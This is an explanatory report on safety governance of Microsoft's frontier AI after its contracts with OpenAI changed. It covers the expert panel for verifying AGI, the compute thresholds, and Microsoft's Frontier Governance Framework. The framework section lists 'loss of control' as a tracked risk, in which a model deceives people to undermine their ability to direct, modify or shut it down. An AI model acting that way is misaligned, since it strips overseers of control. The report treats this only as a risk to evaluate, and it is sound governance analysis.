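# Safety governance of Microsoft's frontier AI after its 2025 agreement with OpenAI

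## What the Microsoft–OpenAI contracts allowed, from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft has been the largest outside investor in OpenAI since 2019. For most of that time, it relied on OpenAI for its most capable AI models and built smaller ones itself. On 28 October 2025, the two companies announced an agreement that lets Microsoft develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own, and on 6 November Microsoft launched a team to pursue "superintelligence", a more ambitious goal. Microsoft now faces questions that had mostly fallen to OpenAI: who tests a new model for dangerous capabilities, what thresholds apply, and who can stop its release.

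AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, used an archived copy to show that this wording has been in place since at least March 2019. In its first announcement of the Microsoft deal, OpenAI (2019) described AGI more loosely as a system that can master a field to world-expert level and master more fields than any one person. A frontier model is a model at or near the limit of what general-purpose AI can do at a given time.

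Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out while training a model. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which is easily confused with FLOPS, the number of operations per second a machine performs. The total depends on both speed and time. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Several laws define a frontier model by its training compute, since a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested what the model can do. Training compute also appears in the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI.

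### The 2019 partnership

Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit to create AGI for the benefit of humanity. The work needed far more money than a non-profit could easily raise. In 2019, OpenAI added a for-profit arm, and Microsoft provided $1 billion and computing infrastructure in return for access to OpenAI's technology (The Daily Star, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*). Microsoft (2019) presented the deal as an exclusive computing partnership on Azure, its cloud platform.

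The companies reconciled the investment with OpenAI's mission by excluding AGI from the deal. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to. In Willison's summary of the AGI clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become void once AGI arrived.

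The text of the 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. It is 36 pages long. A short news item, TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, reports that the contract uses the definition of AGI from OpenAI's charter, changed only from the plural to the singular. That wording suits a mission statement better than a contract, because it doesn't specify how to test whether a system is AGI or who decides. A 2023 agreement reportedly tied AGI to a level of profit instead.

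Earlier filings in the same lawsuit show why Microsoft chose to buy this technology in. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Nadella later testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to "just do our own". Nadella and Scott chose OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Microsoft got exclusive cloud rights and a commercial licence, but no seat on OpenAI's board. It had put in 85 percent of the limited partners' money, which gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions", including any change to OpenAI's corporate structure, and this veto mattered a great deal six years later.

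The line at AGI entangled commerce with safety. It served a public purpose by keeping the most consequential system OpenAI might build under the control of a non-profit. It also made a very large sum of money depend on whether a given system was AGI. It was accompanied by limits on what Microsoft could build for itself, so for some years a private contract determined whether Microsoft would be a frontier developer.

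### The limits on Microsoft before October 2025

The fullest account of those limits comes from an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, who has run Microsoft's consumer AI business since March 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that Microsoft could not pursue its own AGI research or train a model above a certain computing threshold. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), which carries a second interview from the same day, the reporter also wrote that the earlier deal had prevented Microsoft from pursuing AGI, though the company continued to develop smaller language models and algorithms for images and voice. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) also reports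 that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI.

The bar on AGI is the best supported of these claims. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its announcement of the October agreement that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", and the word "now" implies that Microsoft could not do so before. Suleyman similarly said at Microsoft's Build conference in 2026, according to Inc. Russia, that about six months earlier the company had gained formal freedom under its OpenAI contract to pursue superintelligence.

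The end date of the bar is less well sourced. Briefly's summary of a Business Insider interview with Suleyman says the bar would have run through 2030, on the word of one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* gives the same year, also second-hand.

The cap on model size is known only from press reports. Goldman and Kahn give no figure. They write that the companies measured it in FLOPS, which they explain first as calculations per second and then as an approximation of the cumulative computing power behind a model. Only a cumulative total makes sense as a limit on model size, so the contract presumably set the cap in total operations (FLOP). Inc. Russia also reports the cap without a number and attributes it to the original 2019 partnership. But it misdates the revision that lifted the limits to November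 2025, so it may be wrong about 2019 too, and the cap may have come in with a later deal, in 2021 or 2023. Without the figure, nobody outside the two companies can say how far below the frontier the cap held Microsoft, or whether they raised it as models grew.

While it lasted, the ceiling on training compute had one of the effects of a safety rule, because it left one fewer company training models at the largest scale. But neither Goldman and Kahn nor Axios reports a safety reason for it, and the two companies were free to drop it whenever both wanted to. The limits also continued to affect Microsoft after they ended. Suleyman told Axios in November 2025 that it would take "a good year or two" before his team was producing frontier models, which puts the first of them between late 2026 and late 2027.

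### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft won its release from these limits while negotiating over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose, which Microsoft could veto. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding its approval because it wanted to remove the AGI clause. On 11 September 2025 the companies signed a memorandum of understanding, which Microsoft (2025) described as non-binding. GeekWire's documents show that they gave themselves 45 days to finish the terms. The definitive agreement followed on 28 October.

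OpenAI's announcement sets out the terms that bear on Microsoft's own models:

- Microsoft can pursue AGI alone or with third parties.
- Its rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and now include models from after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- Its rights to OpenAI's research methods end sooner, when an independent expert panel verifies a declaration of AGI by OpenAI or at the end of 2030, whichever comes first.
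- If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) to develop AGI before a declaration, compute thresholds apply to the resulting models.

Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's IP and to offering OpenAI's models to developers through Azure until AGI. The companies would continue to share revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft took a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI, which the companies valued at about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

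The announcement's only safety condition on Microsoft is the phrase about guardrails, which concerns OpenAI's models after AGI. OpenAI did not say what the guardrails are or who judges them appropriate. It listed no safety condition on Microsoft's new freedom to build AGI itself. The public officials who reviewed the restructuring also focused on OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune in a statement that his office had secured concessions to ensure that safety would come first and that OpenAI would stay in the state (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*).

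### Research IP, weights and code

The October agreement splits OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) into two categories, which matters a great deal to a company that trains its own models. Research IP means the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and systems. OpenAI excluded from research IP the model architecture (the design of the network), the weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned in training), the code for running and fine-tuning a model, and anything to do with data-centre hardware and software.

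With the weights, architecture and code, Microsoft can run an OpenAI model on its own servers, sell it, and adapt it to a customer's needs. To make the next model, a developer also needs to know which data to use and in what proportions, how to keep a very large training run stable, how to set up the later stages in which a model learns from feedback, and which of the obvious ideas have already failed. Research IP contains this knowledge, which can save a laboratory many expensive experiments. Nolan likewise concluded at the time that Microsoft could see OpenAI's optimisation methods and training infrastructure and apply what it learned to its own AGI models.

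The two kinds of rights also expire differently. Microsoft keeps its rights to the finished models through 2032 whatever happens. It loses its rights to the methods by the end of 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI. Because verification would end those rights just when the methods had proved most valuable, Microsoft had a reason to learn them quickly.

The definition of research IP is ambiguous about internal models. OpenAI wrote that research IP includes "models intended for internal deployment or research only", and then that "beyond that" it does not include architecture or weights. On a plain reading, Microsoft has rights to the internal models too, for the shorter period. Nolan, however, reported that Microsoft would not get the weights or core architectural details of any model that counts as research. The public summary does not make clear which reading is correct. This matters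 because a laboratory's strongest model at any moment may be one that it has not released.

### The compute thresholds

The fourth term in the list above replaces the old cap with a narrower one. According to OpenAI, it applies only when Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to pursue AGI, and only before AGI has been declared. A model that Microsoft builds entirely with its own methods is not covered, whatever its size.

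OpenAI gave no number for the thresholds. In October 2025 it said only that they are "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". "Size of systems" could refer to the total number of operations in a training run or to the scale of the computer that performs it. OpenAI also did not explain what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Microsoft might have to stop, ask for consent, or pay. The thresholds did not constrain Microsoft at the start, but because they are fixed, leading models will get closer to them as training runs grow.

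The methods that would help Microsoft most in training a frontier model are also OpenAI's research IP, so using them to build AGI makes the model subject to the thresholds. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a particular Microsoft model uses them. At Build in 2026, Suleyman presented MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters. According to Inc. Russia, he emphasized that Microsoft had trained it from scratch on commercially licensed data, without distillation, which is training on the outputs of another model, from other developers' models. Training without distillation means that Microsoft did not copy OpenAI's models in this way, but its engineers may still have used OpenAI's methods, as the October agreement entitled them to do.

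### The statements of February and April 2026

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the announcements did not change the terms they had set out in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and the revenue share continued. The companies added that the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's income from partnerships with other cloud providers. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were also unchanged. The October terms included the compute thresholds, so the statement in effect publicly confirmed that these were still in force.

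Two months later the companies amended the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced the changes on 27 April, and Microsoft published the same text. The amendment makes Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, but the licence still runs through 2032. OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider, though Azure is its primary partner and receives new products first in most cases. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

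The table compares the terms. "Not mentioned" means that the companies' announcement of that date did not mention the term. The second row is based largely on press reports.

| Date | Microsoft's freedom to build AGI | Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusivity | Revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Not mentioned | Some pre-AGI technologies | Microsoft is exclusive cloud provider and preferred commercial partner | Not mentioned |
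| Before October 2025, as reported | None, reportedly through 2030; cap on model size, figure unknown | Ends at AGI | Exclusive licence to GPT-3 reported in 2020 | In place |
| 28 October 2025 | Free, alone or with others; compute thresholds if it uses OpenAI's IP before a declaration | Models and products through 2032; research IP until verified AGI or through 2030 | IP and Azure API exclusive until AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI |
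| 27 February 2026 | October terms stand | October terms stand | October terms stand | October terms stand |
| 27 April 2026 | Not mentioned | Models and products through 2032; research IP not mentioned | Non-exclusive; Azure is primary cloud | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

Willison took the words about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended, "as far as I can tell", and noted that The Verge had come to the same conclusion. This is clearly right for the payments, which a declaration of AGI no longer stops. But the announcement does not mention AGI, the expert panel, research IP or the compute thresholds.

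No public information shows whether the thresholds survived April 2026. The companies called the April deal an amended agreement, and an amendment normally leaves in force whatever it does not change, which suggests the thresholds survived. But the October thresholds applied only until someone declared AGI. If the companies abolished the whole procedure for declaring it, that time limit lost its meaning, and they would have had to drop the thresholds or set a new end date. Suleyman's remark at Build helps only a little. He traced Microsoft's freedom to a change about six months earlier, which fits the October agreement much better than the April amendment, so he did not present April as the moment when a remaining restriction ended.

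It is also unclear whether Microsoft still has rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or has given them up. The April licence covers "models and products", the phrase the companies used in October for everything except research. Microsoft's team has said it wants to train frontier models of every size with its own data and computing power, and access to the methods would affect how fast it can do so. That access matters less for oversight. Even if the thresholds are still in force, they are private limits set at a level only the two companies know. The companies can agree to waive them, and Microsoft can avoid them entirely by training without OpenAI's IP.

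## The expert panel on AGI: safety check or commercial trigger

The expert panel looked more like oversight than any other part of the October 2025 agreement. People outside both companies would check a claim about how capable an AI system was, and billions of dollars would depend on their answer. Whether the panel was a safety measure depends on what it would decide and what would follow from its decision.

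### Who could declare AGI before the panel

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to Nolan. The Information reported that OpenAI's board held this power and could move to cut off Microsoft's access to the technology if it judged that the AI could outsmart humans. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

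While the companies were negotiating OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, Windows Central reported. Microsoft could have sued OpenAI for bad faith, but the case might have taken a very long time. The commentary *OpenAI has an AGI problem* argues that OpenAI had an incentive to declare AGI as early as possible to regain control of its IP, while Microsoft would benefit from any delay.

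OpenAI also had a reason to give up the clause. Windows Central's *Is AGI finally in OpenAI's grasp?* relays a report that OpenAI wanted to scrap it to secure more investment from Microsoft. An investor will pay less for technology that it may lose just when it becomes most valuable.

The companies' 2023 agreement had reportedly limited OpenAI's discretion. Willison quotes The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave its investors, according to which OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same reporting but says the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter. The 2023 agreement is not public, so it is unclear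 whether profit was the only test or whether the systems also had to pass a test of capability.

Neither version is a good measure of danger, because a model could help someone make a biological weapon without earning much money, and a very profitable model could be harmless. The quoted wording also required only that OpenAI have systems that could earn $100 billion, not that it had already earned the money. That made the test a forecast, and two companies with opposite interests could easily have disagreed about it. This may be why Microsoft still worried about an early declaration of AGI when OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

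### What the panel changed, and what the companies kept private

Under the October agreement, OpenAI would declare AGI and the panel would then verify the declaration. On the published terms, the panel could not open an inquiry of its own, so it would have had no role if OpenAI made no declaration, however capable OpenAI's models became. It also had no role in Microsoft's own work on AGI.

They left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the panel:

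- who would sit on it, and who would choose and pay them;
- which definition of AGI they would apply, and what evidence would satisfy it;
- whether they could test the model themselves or would rely on OpenAI's results;
- how they would vote, how long they could take, and whether they would publish their reasons;
- whether either company could appeal.

Ars Technica noted at the time, in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel or how members would be chosen. Neither company appears to have disclosed this since. The joint statement of February 2026, which OpenAI published, confirmed that the contract still defined AGI but did not give the definition. It could have been the charter's wording, the profit test of 2023 or something newer. If it was still the profit test, the panel would have been checking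 an estimate of earnings, which requires accounting expertise as much as AI expertise.

### The argument that the panel was useful oversight

Support for the panel as oversight was mild. Ars Technica wrote that it "adds oversight" to a decision with billions of dollars at stake. TechRadar called the arrangement arguably one of the most important updates to the contract, since OpenAI could no longer declare AGI without approval from outside experts. Neither outlet called the panel a safety measure. There is a stronger argument for the panel as oversight, but it has no prominent advocate.

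A developer controls nearly all the evidence about its own model, because it has the model, the test results and the staff who know how to get the best performance out of it. Its claims are less credible when it also has a financial stake in the conclusion. The October agreement took away OpenAI's power to make the final decision on whether it had achieved AGI. Two of the largest companies in AI accepted, in a binding contract, that outsiders could overrule a frontier developer about what its own system could do. The contract also had a counterparty with the money and the motive to enforce it, which voluntary safety pledges usually lack. If experts can verify AGI, they can presumably also verify narrower claims that matter more for safety, such as whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack.

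This argument about precedent is reasonable, but the panel would have stopped OpenAI from overstating what its AI could do, while safety oversight mostly has to deal with developers that understate it, because they have missed a dangerous capability or would prefer not to mention it. A panel that only OpenAI could convene would never have found such an omission. A precedent also requires that the panel was actually used, and no public record shows that the companies ever appointed a member.

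### The argument that it was a commercial device

The Decoder, a German news site on AI, took the opposite view within days. In *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, it wrote that AGI had gone from a scientific milestone to a "bargaining chip" between two companies. Its longer piece, *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*, collects earlier statements about AGI from the companies and their chief executives. OpenAI's Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said that companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In March 2025 OpenAI had described the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, yet the contract made large sums and rights depend on a single yes-or-no event.

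The Decoder went further than the evidence when it wrote that the companies would appoint the panel and ultimately make the decision themselves. OpenAI's announcement described the panel as independent and did not mention who would appoint it. Secrecy about the members is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the companies would have controlled them.

The published terms support the commercial reading much better than the safety reading. Verification would have ended the revenue share and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods, and the arrival of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity. All of these consequences concern money or property. The companies announced no safety test that an AGI system would have to pass, no pause before its release and no duty to inform a government. Nolan called the panel a win for Microsoft, a description that fits protection against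 a business partner. Commercial contracts often provide for an independent expert to settle a valuation or decide whether a milestone payment is due, and the panel closely fits that pattern. An independent panel could still have been honest and competent, but it would have been deciding what the companies owed each other.

### The guardrails on post-AGI models

The one safety phrase in the October announcement, about "appropriate safety guardrails" on post-AGI models, leaves unclear who would be responsible for them. Microsoft might have had to add protections to the models before selling them, or OpenAI might have been entitled to withhold a model until protections were in place. The second arrangement would have given OpenAI some control over Microsoft's products.

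The companies do not appear to have defined the guardrails since. The phrase presumably still applied in February 2026, when they confirmed the October terms. In its April announcement, OpenAI mentioned neither post-AGI models nor guardrails. The duty may remain in the contract, or it may have disappeared along with the distinction between pre- and post-AGI models. Even if it remains, it would not help much, because it begins only after AGI, and without the panel or a replacement nobody can establish that AGI has arrived. It also never covered the models Microsoft trains itself.

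### What a declaration about GPT-6 Astra would have done

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Reporters disagreed about how official this was. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, while Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found no formal claim in the launch materials. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted from The New Stack in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*),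 which fits Business Standard's reading better. That reply would hardly have counted as a declaration even under the October terms.

If OpenAI had declared that it had reached AGI and the panel had met, the most striking evidence would have been Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize. The benchmark puts an AI agent into an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions, and the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of the environments. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the benchmark, meaning that it had almost no room left to improve, but Business Standard explains that the score depended on the test setup. Astra scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7 percent under ARC Prize's standard test, which removes that reasoning after every move so that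 models from different companies can be compared fairly. ARC Prize declined to treat the result as proof of AGI because the environments, unlike the real world, are closed and follow fixed rules.

The charter defines AGI in terms of work, and the evidence on that was more mixed. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate a workflow of several steps. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that OpenAI did not publish a score on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations. The newsletter also concedes that GDPval's one-shot tasks fall short of whole jobs, so a high score would not have proved AGI. To apply the charter, a panel would have had to decide how far such results extend to most of the economy,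 while the profit test would have required a financial forecast. The verdict on Astra could have gone either way depending on the panel's criteria, which the companies never published.

The table traces the consequences if the panel had said yes, and what an identical claim would do now.

| Term | Verified AGI under the October 2025 terms | The same claim after April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share | Ends, with payments made over a longer period | No effect; OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap |
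| Microsoft's exclusive rights | End | No effect; they have already ended |
| Licence to models and products | Continues through 2032, with undefined guardrails on post-AGI models | Continues through 2032; guardrails not mentioned |
| Rights to research methods | End more than four years early | Unknown |
| Compute thresholds on Microsoft models that use OpenAI's IP | Stop applying once OpenAI declares AGI | Unknown |
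| Safety tests or a pause for Astra | None announced | None announced |

OpenAI wrote that the compute thresholds applied before AGI "being declared", whereas the revenue share and research rights lasted until the panel verified AGI. Read literally, these terms would oddly have let an unverified declaration lift the size limit on models that a second developer, Microsoft, built with OpenAI's IP. The panel's verdict would not have changed the Astra that customers received. If the panel had rejected the claim, Microsoft would have kept its other rights, but the public terms do not show whether the thresholds would have returned.

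OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, did affect Astra's release. The framework has a "critical" level for cybersecurity. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing once it determined that Astra could reach that level, and that it limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI was judging its own model, and no law required it to wait, because the American review that Brockman cited was voluntary and Europe has no check before release, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Still, a threshold for one capability changed who could use the model and when, and the AGI clause contained nothing comparable, even in its October form.

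### Whether the panel still exists

When the companies announced the April 2026 amendment, several outlets reported the end of the AGI clause as fact. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* did so in its headline. In Brazil, Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) also reported that there was no longer an independent panel or any formal obligation for OpenAI to announce that it had reached AGI.

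The companies' own wording was narrower. Their phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" covers only OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Anything beyond that is inference, and the more careful writers, including Willison, said so. The Verge's report, reposted as *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract*, argued that technology progress "under any reasonable logic includes AGI". Exame's account follows The Verge's closely, even describing the change as the second renegotiation of the clause, so it probably should not count as separate confirmation.

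By April the expert panel had lost most of its function, because the revenue share no longer depended on its verdict on AGI and Microsoft had no exclusivity left to lose. Only the rights to research methods could still have depended on the panel's verification, and the companies did not mention those rights.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, supplied better evidence in September, four months after the amendment. Asked about a formal declaration of AGI, he said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to The New Stack's account, which Siegler quotes. Tech Trenches gives his words as "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". If he was right, a verdict on AGI no longer changes either company's rights, and the panel has no purpose. The panel is therefore very likely defunct.

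His answer at a press briefing does not settle what happened to Microsoft's research rights or the compute thresholds, and only the contract would. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported that OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026 for a stock market listing. American companies that go public generally have to file their material contracts, with some passages blacked out, so a public filing could eventually show what became of the panel.

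## Microsoft's position: its existing framework covers its own models

Microsoft bases its case for how it oversees its own models on internal policy, not on the expert panel or any contract with OpenAI. Microsoft says that one programme governs every AI model it builds, and that its Frontier Governance Framework adds further duties for the most capable ones. It published the framework in February 2025, eight months before it became free to pursue AGI.

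### One programme for every model

The programme's rules are in the Responsible AI Standard, an internal policy Microsoft first issued in 2019. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of the Standard, with one chapter on AI that Microsoft develops and a new one on other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys. The developer chapter has separate rules for models, the platform services customers build on, and finished applications.

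Core requirements apply at each of these layers. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, AI agents, or chatbots that people may become attached to. The Standard includes the framework as one of these scenarios. Microsoft says the Standard's requirements for models lead teams to the same expectations as the framework.

Microsoft also points to how much it reviews. Between July 2025 and June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for guidance before release. Another programme handled more than 450 "sensitive uses", meaning uses that could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. These figures indicate a large and active process, but not how often a review changed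 or stopped a product.

Microsoft uses a second tier to keep its safety testing proportionate. Many of its models are built for speed and low cost, and the company sees little point in testing each one for the ability to help build a nuclear weapon. The framework therefore covers only threats to national security and large-scale threats to public safety, and the general programme covers everything else. The framework grew out of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024.

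### Which models the framework covers

The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* tracks five high-risk capabilities:

- **CBRN weapons:** giving significant help to someone who wants to develop and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Offensive cyberoperations:** giving significant help to someone who wants to carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks.
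- **Advanced autonomy:** completing expert-level tasks without human help, including AI research and development.
- **Loss of control:** undermining human control, for example by deception, so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour at scale.

Microsoft screens a model in two cases. The first is when the model falls under the frontier provisions of applicable laws, and Microsoft gives the EU AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York as examples. The second is after substantial fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data), whether Microsoft or another developer made the original model.

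Fine-tuning counts as substantial when it uses more than one third of the compute used to train the base model. If the base model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, Microsoft has to screen the new version once fine-tuning uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would take about 29 days to do that much computation. Adapting a model to one customer's documents takes far less compute, so the rule mostly applies to projects that come close to building a new model.

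Developers often keep their training compute secret. When Microsoft does not know the figure for another company's frontier model, it assumes a base of 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the limit at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The same cluster would reach that in less than ten days. For the largest models, this default is stricter than the ordinary rule. If the base model had used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the ordinary limit would be 10²⁶, thirty times the default. Microsoft therefore has to screen more of its fine-tuned versions of a very large model when it does not know how much compute the base model used.

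### From screening to a risk rating

In the first stage, the leading indicator assessment, Microsoft runs benchmarks on six general abilities that it regards as precursors to dangerous capabilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy with planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering. It does not yet test for the dangerous capabilities themselves. A model that is weak at all six abilities is unlikely to be much help to a weapons programme.

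The benchmarks must be hard enough to separate the best models, so Microsoft generally uses only those on which the leading models score below 70 percent. Each must also measure an advanced general ability and contain enough questions to even out random variation in a model's answers. Microsoft calls general benchmarks the most useful early signal available now, and intends to move towards screening directly for the tracked capabilities as evaluations improve.

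Microsoft runs the screening during pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large body of data), at the end of pre-training, after post-training (the later phase that shapes how the model behaves), and before deployment. It then repeats it at least every six months, because better tools and further fine-tuning can make a finished model more capable. Testing during training lets Microsoft pause and add protections before it has spent the whole training budget.

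If a model shows "frontier capabilities", Microsoft runs the deeper capability assessment, which tests for the dangerous capability itself. Before the tests, it works with outside experts to describe who might misuse the model, how, and which technical obstacles they would face. Evaluators then attack and measure the model, and record their methods, assumptions and any doubts about whether a test is valid.

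Microsoft's evaluators also practise elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best possible performance, because a test that relies on a model's first answer can miss an ability that a determined attacker would bring out. They may fine-tune the model for the task, improve their prompts, connect the model to tools, or set several agents to work together. They are supposed to allow for the resources that the attackers in each scenario would have.

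The evaluators may also consider factors outside the model, such as protections in the surrounding product and the help that people can already get elsewhere, including from open-weight models that anyone can download. Comparing a model with what is already available is a reasonable way to measure how much danger it adds, but it could also lower the model's rating because another developer has already released something similar.

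Microsoft promises to involve qualified third parties in ways that suit a model's risk, but it sets the terms. Its internal experts, who are independent of the team building the model, decide whether to involve outsiders, who either test the model themselves or only review Microsoft's tests. Over the past year, Microsoft worked with ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with two government bodies that evaluate advanced models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. These totals cover Microsoft's AI technologies in general, so they do not show how much outside testing any one frontier model received.

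The deeper assessment ends with a rating for the model as it stands before Microsoft adds protections. The framework describes the levels in words for three of the five capabilities, paraphrased here:

| Level | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyberoperations | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Doesn't answer questions about developing or delivering such weapons, or repeats public information | Helps gather public information about security threats, but can't usefully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person under an hour |
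| Medium | Gives some help to a PhD-level expert who is developing a known threat | Helps an unskilled attacker with simple phishing, spoofing or deception by partly automating the planning, but not the execution | Completes software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs a person when complex errors occur |
| High | Meaningfully helps an expert develop and deliver a new threat, or someone with, say, a science degree develop and deliver a known one | Meaningfully helps an attacker of low to medium skill mount highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example by finding unknown software flaws | Completes a range of general tasks worth several days of human work and corrects its own complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding at expert level |
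| Critical | Meaningfully helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for an unskilled person | Meaningfully helps an unskilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or lets well-funded experts use new methods against hardened targets | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost and greatly speeds it up |

Under its general programme, Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium. A model rated high or critical needs further review and protections before release. The framework does not quantify "meaningful" help, which leaves a lot to judgement. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science of evaluation is young, but critics want them to be more precise. The levels for autonomy are the easiest to check because they refer to hours and days of human work.

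Microsoft promises in its framework to rate every tracked capability, but the framework has no levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation, so it cannot yet rate models on either. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to evaluate these two capabilities before deployment and how much risk to accept.

### Security, safety measures and the promise to pause

Microsoft bases a model's security on the rating it receives before protections are applied. Someone who steals the weights can remove the model's trained refusals and run it without Microsoft's filters. Every model that enters screening gets baseline security. For models rated high, the measures should withstand most criminal groups and insider threats. Microsoft restricts who can reach the weights, encrypts them, and runs simulated attempts to steal them.

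For critical models, Microsoft promises its strongest protection but admits that the methods need further work. It expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a slow connection gives defenders more time to notice a theft.

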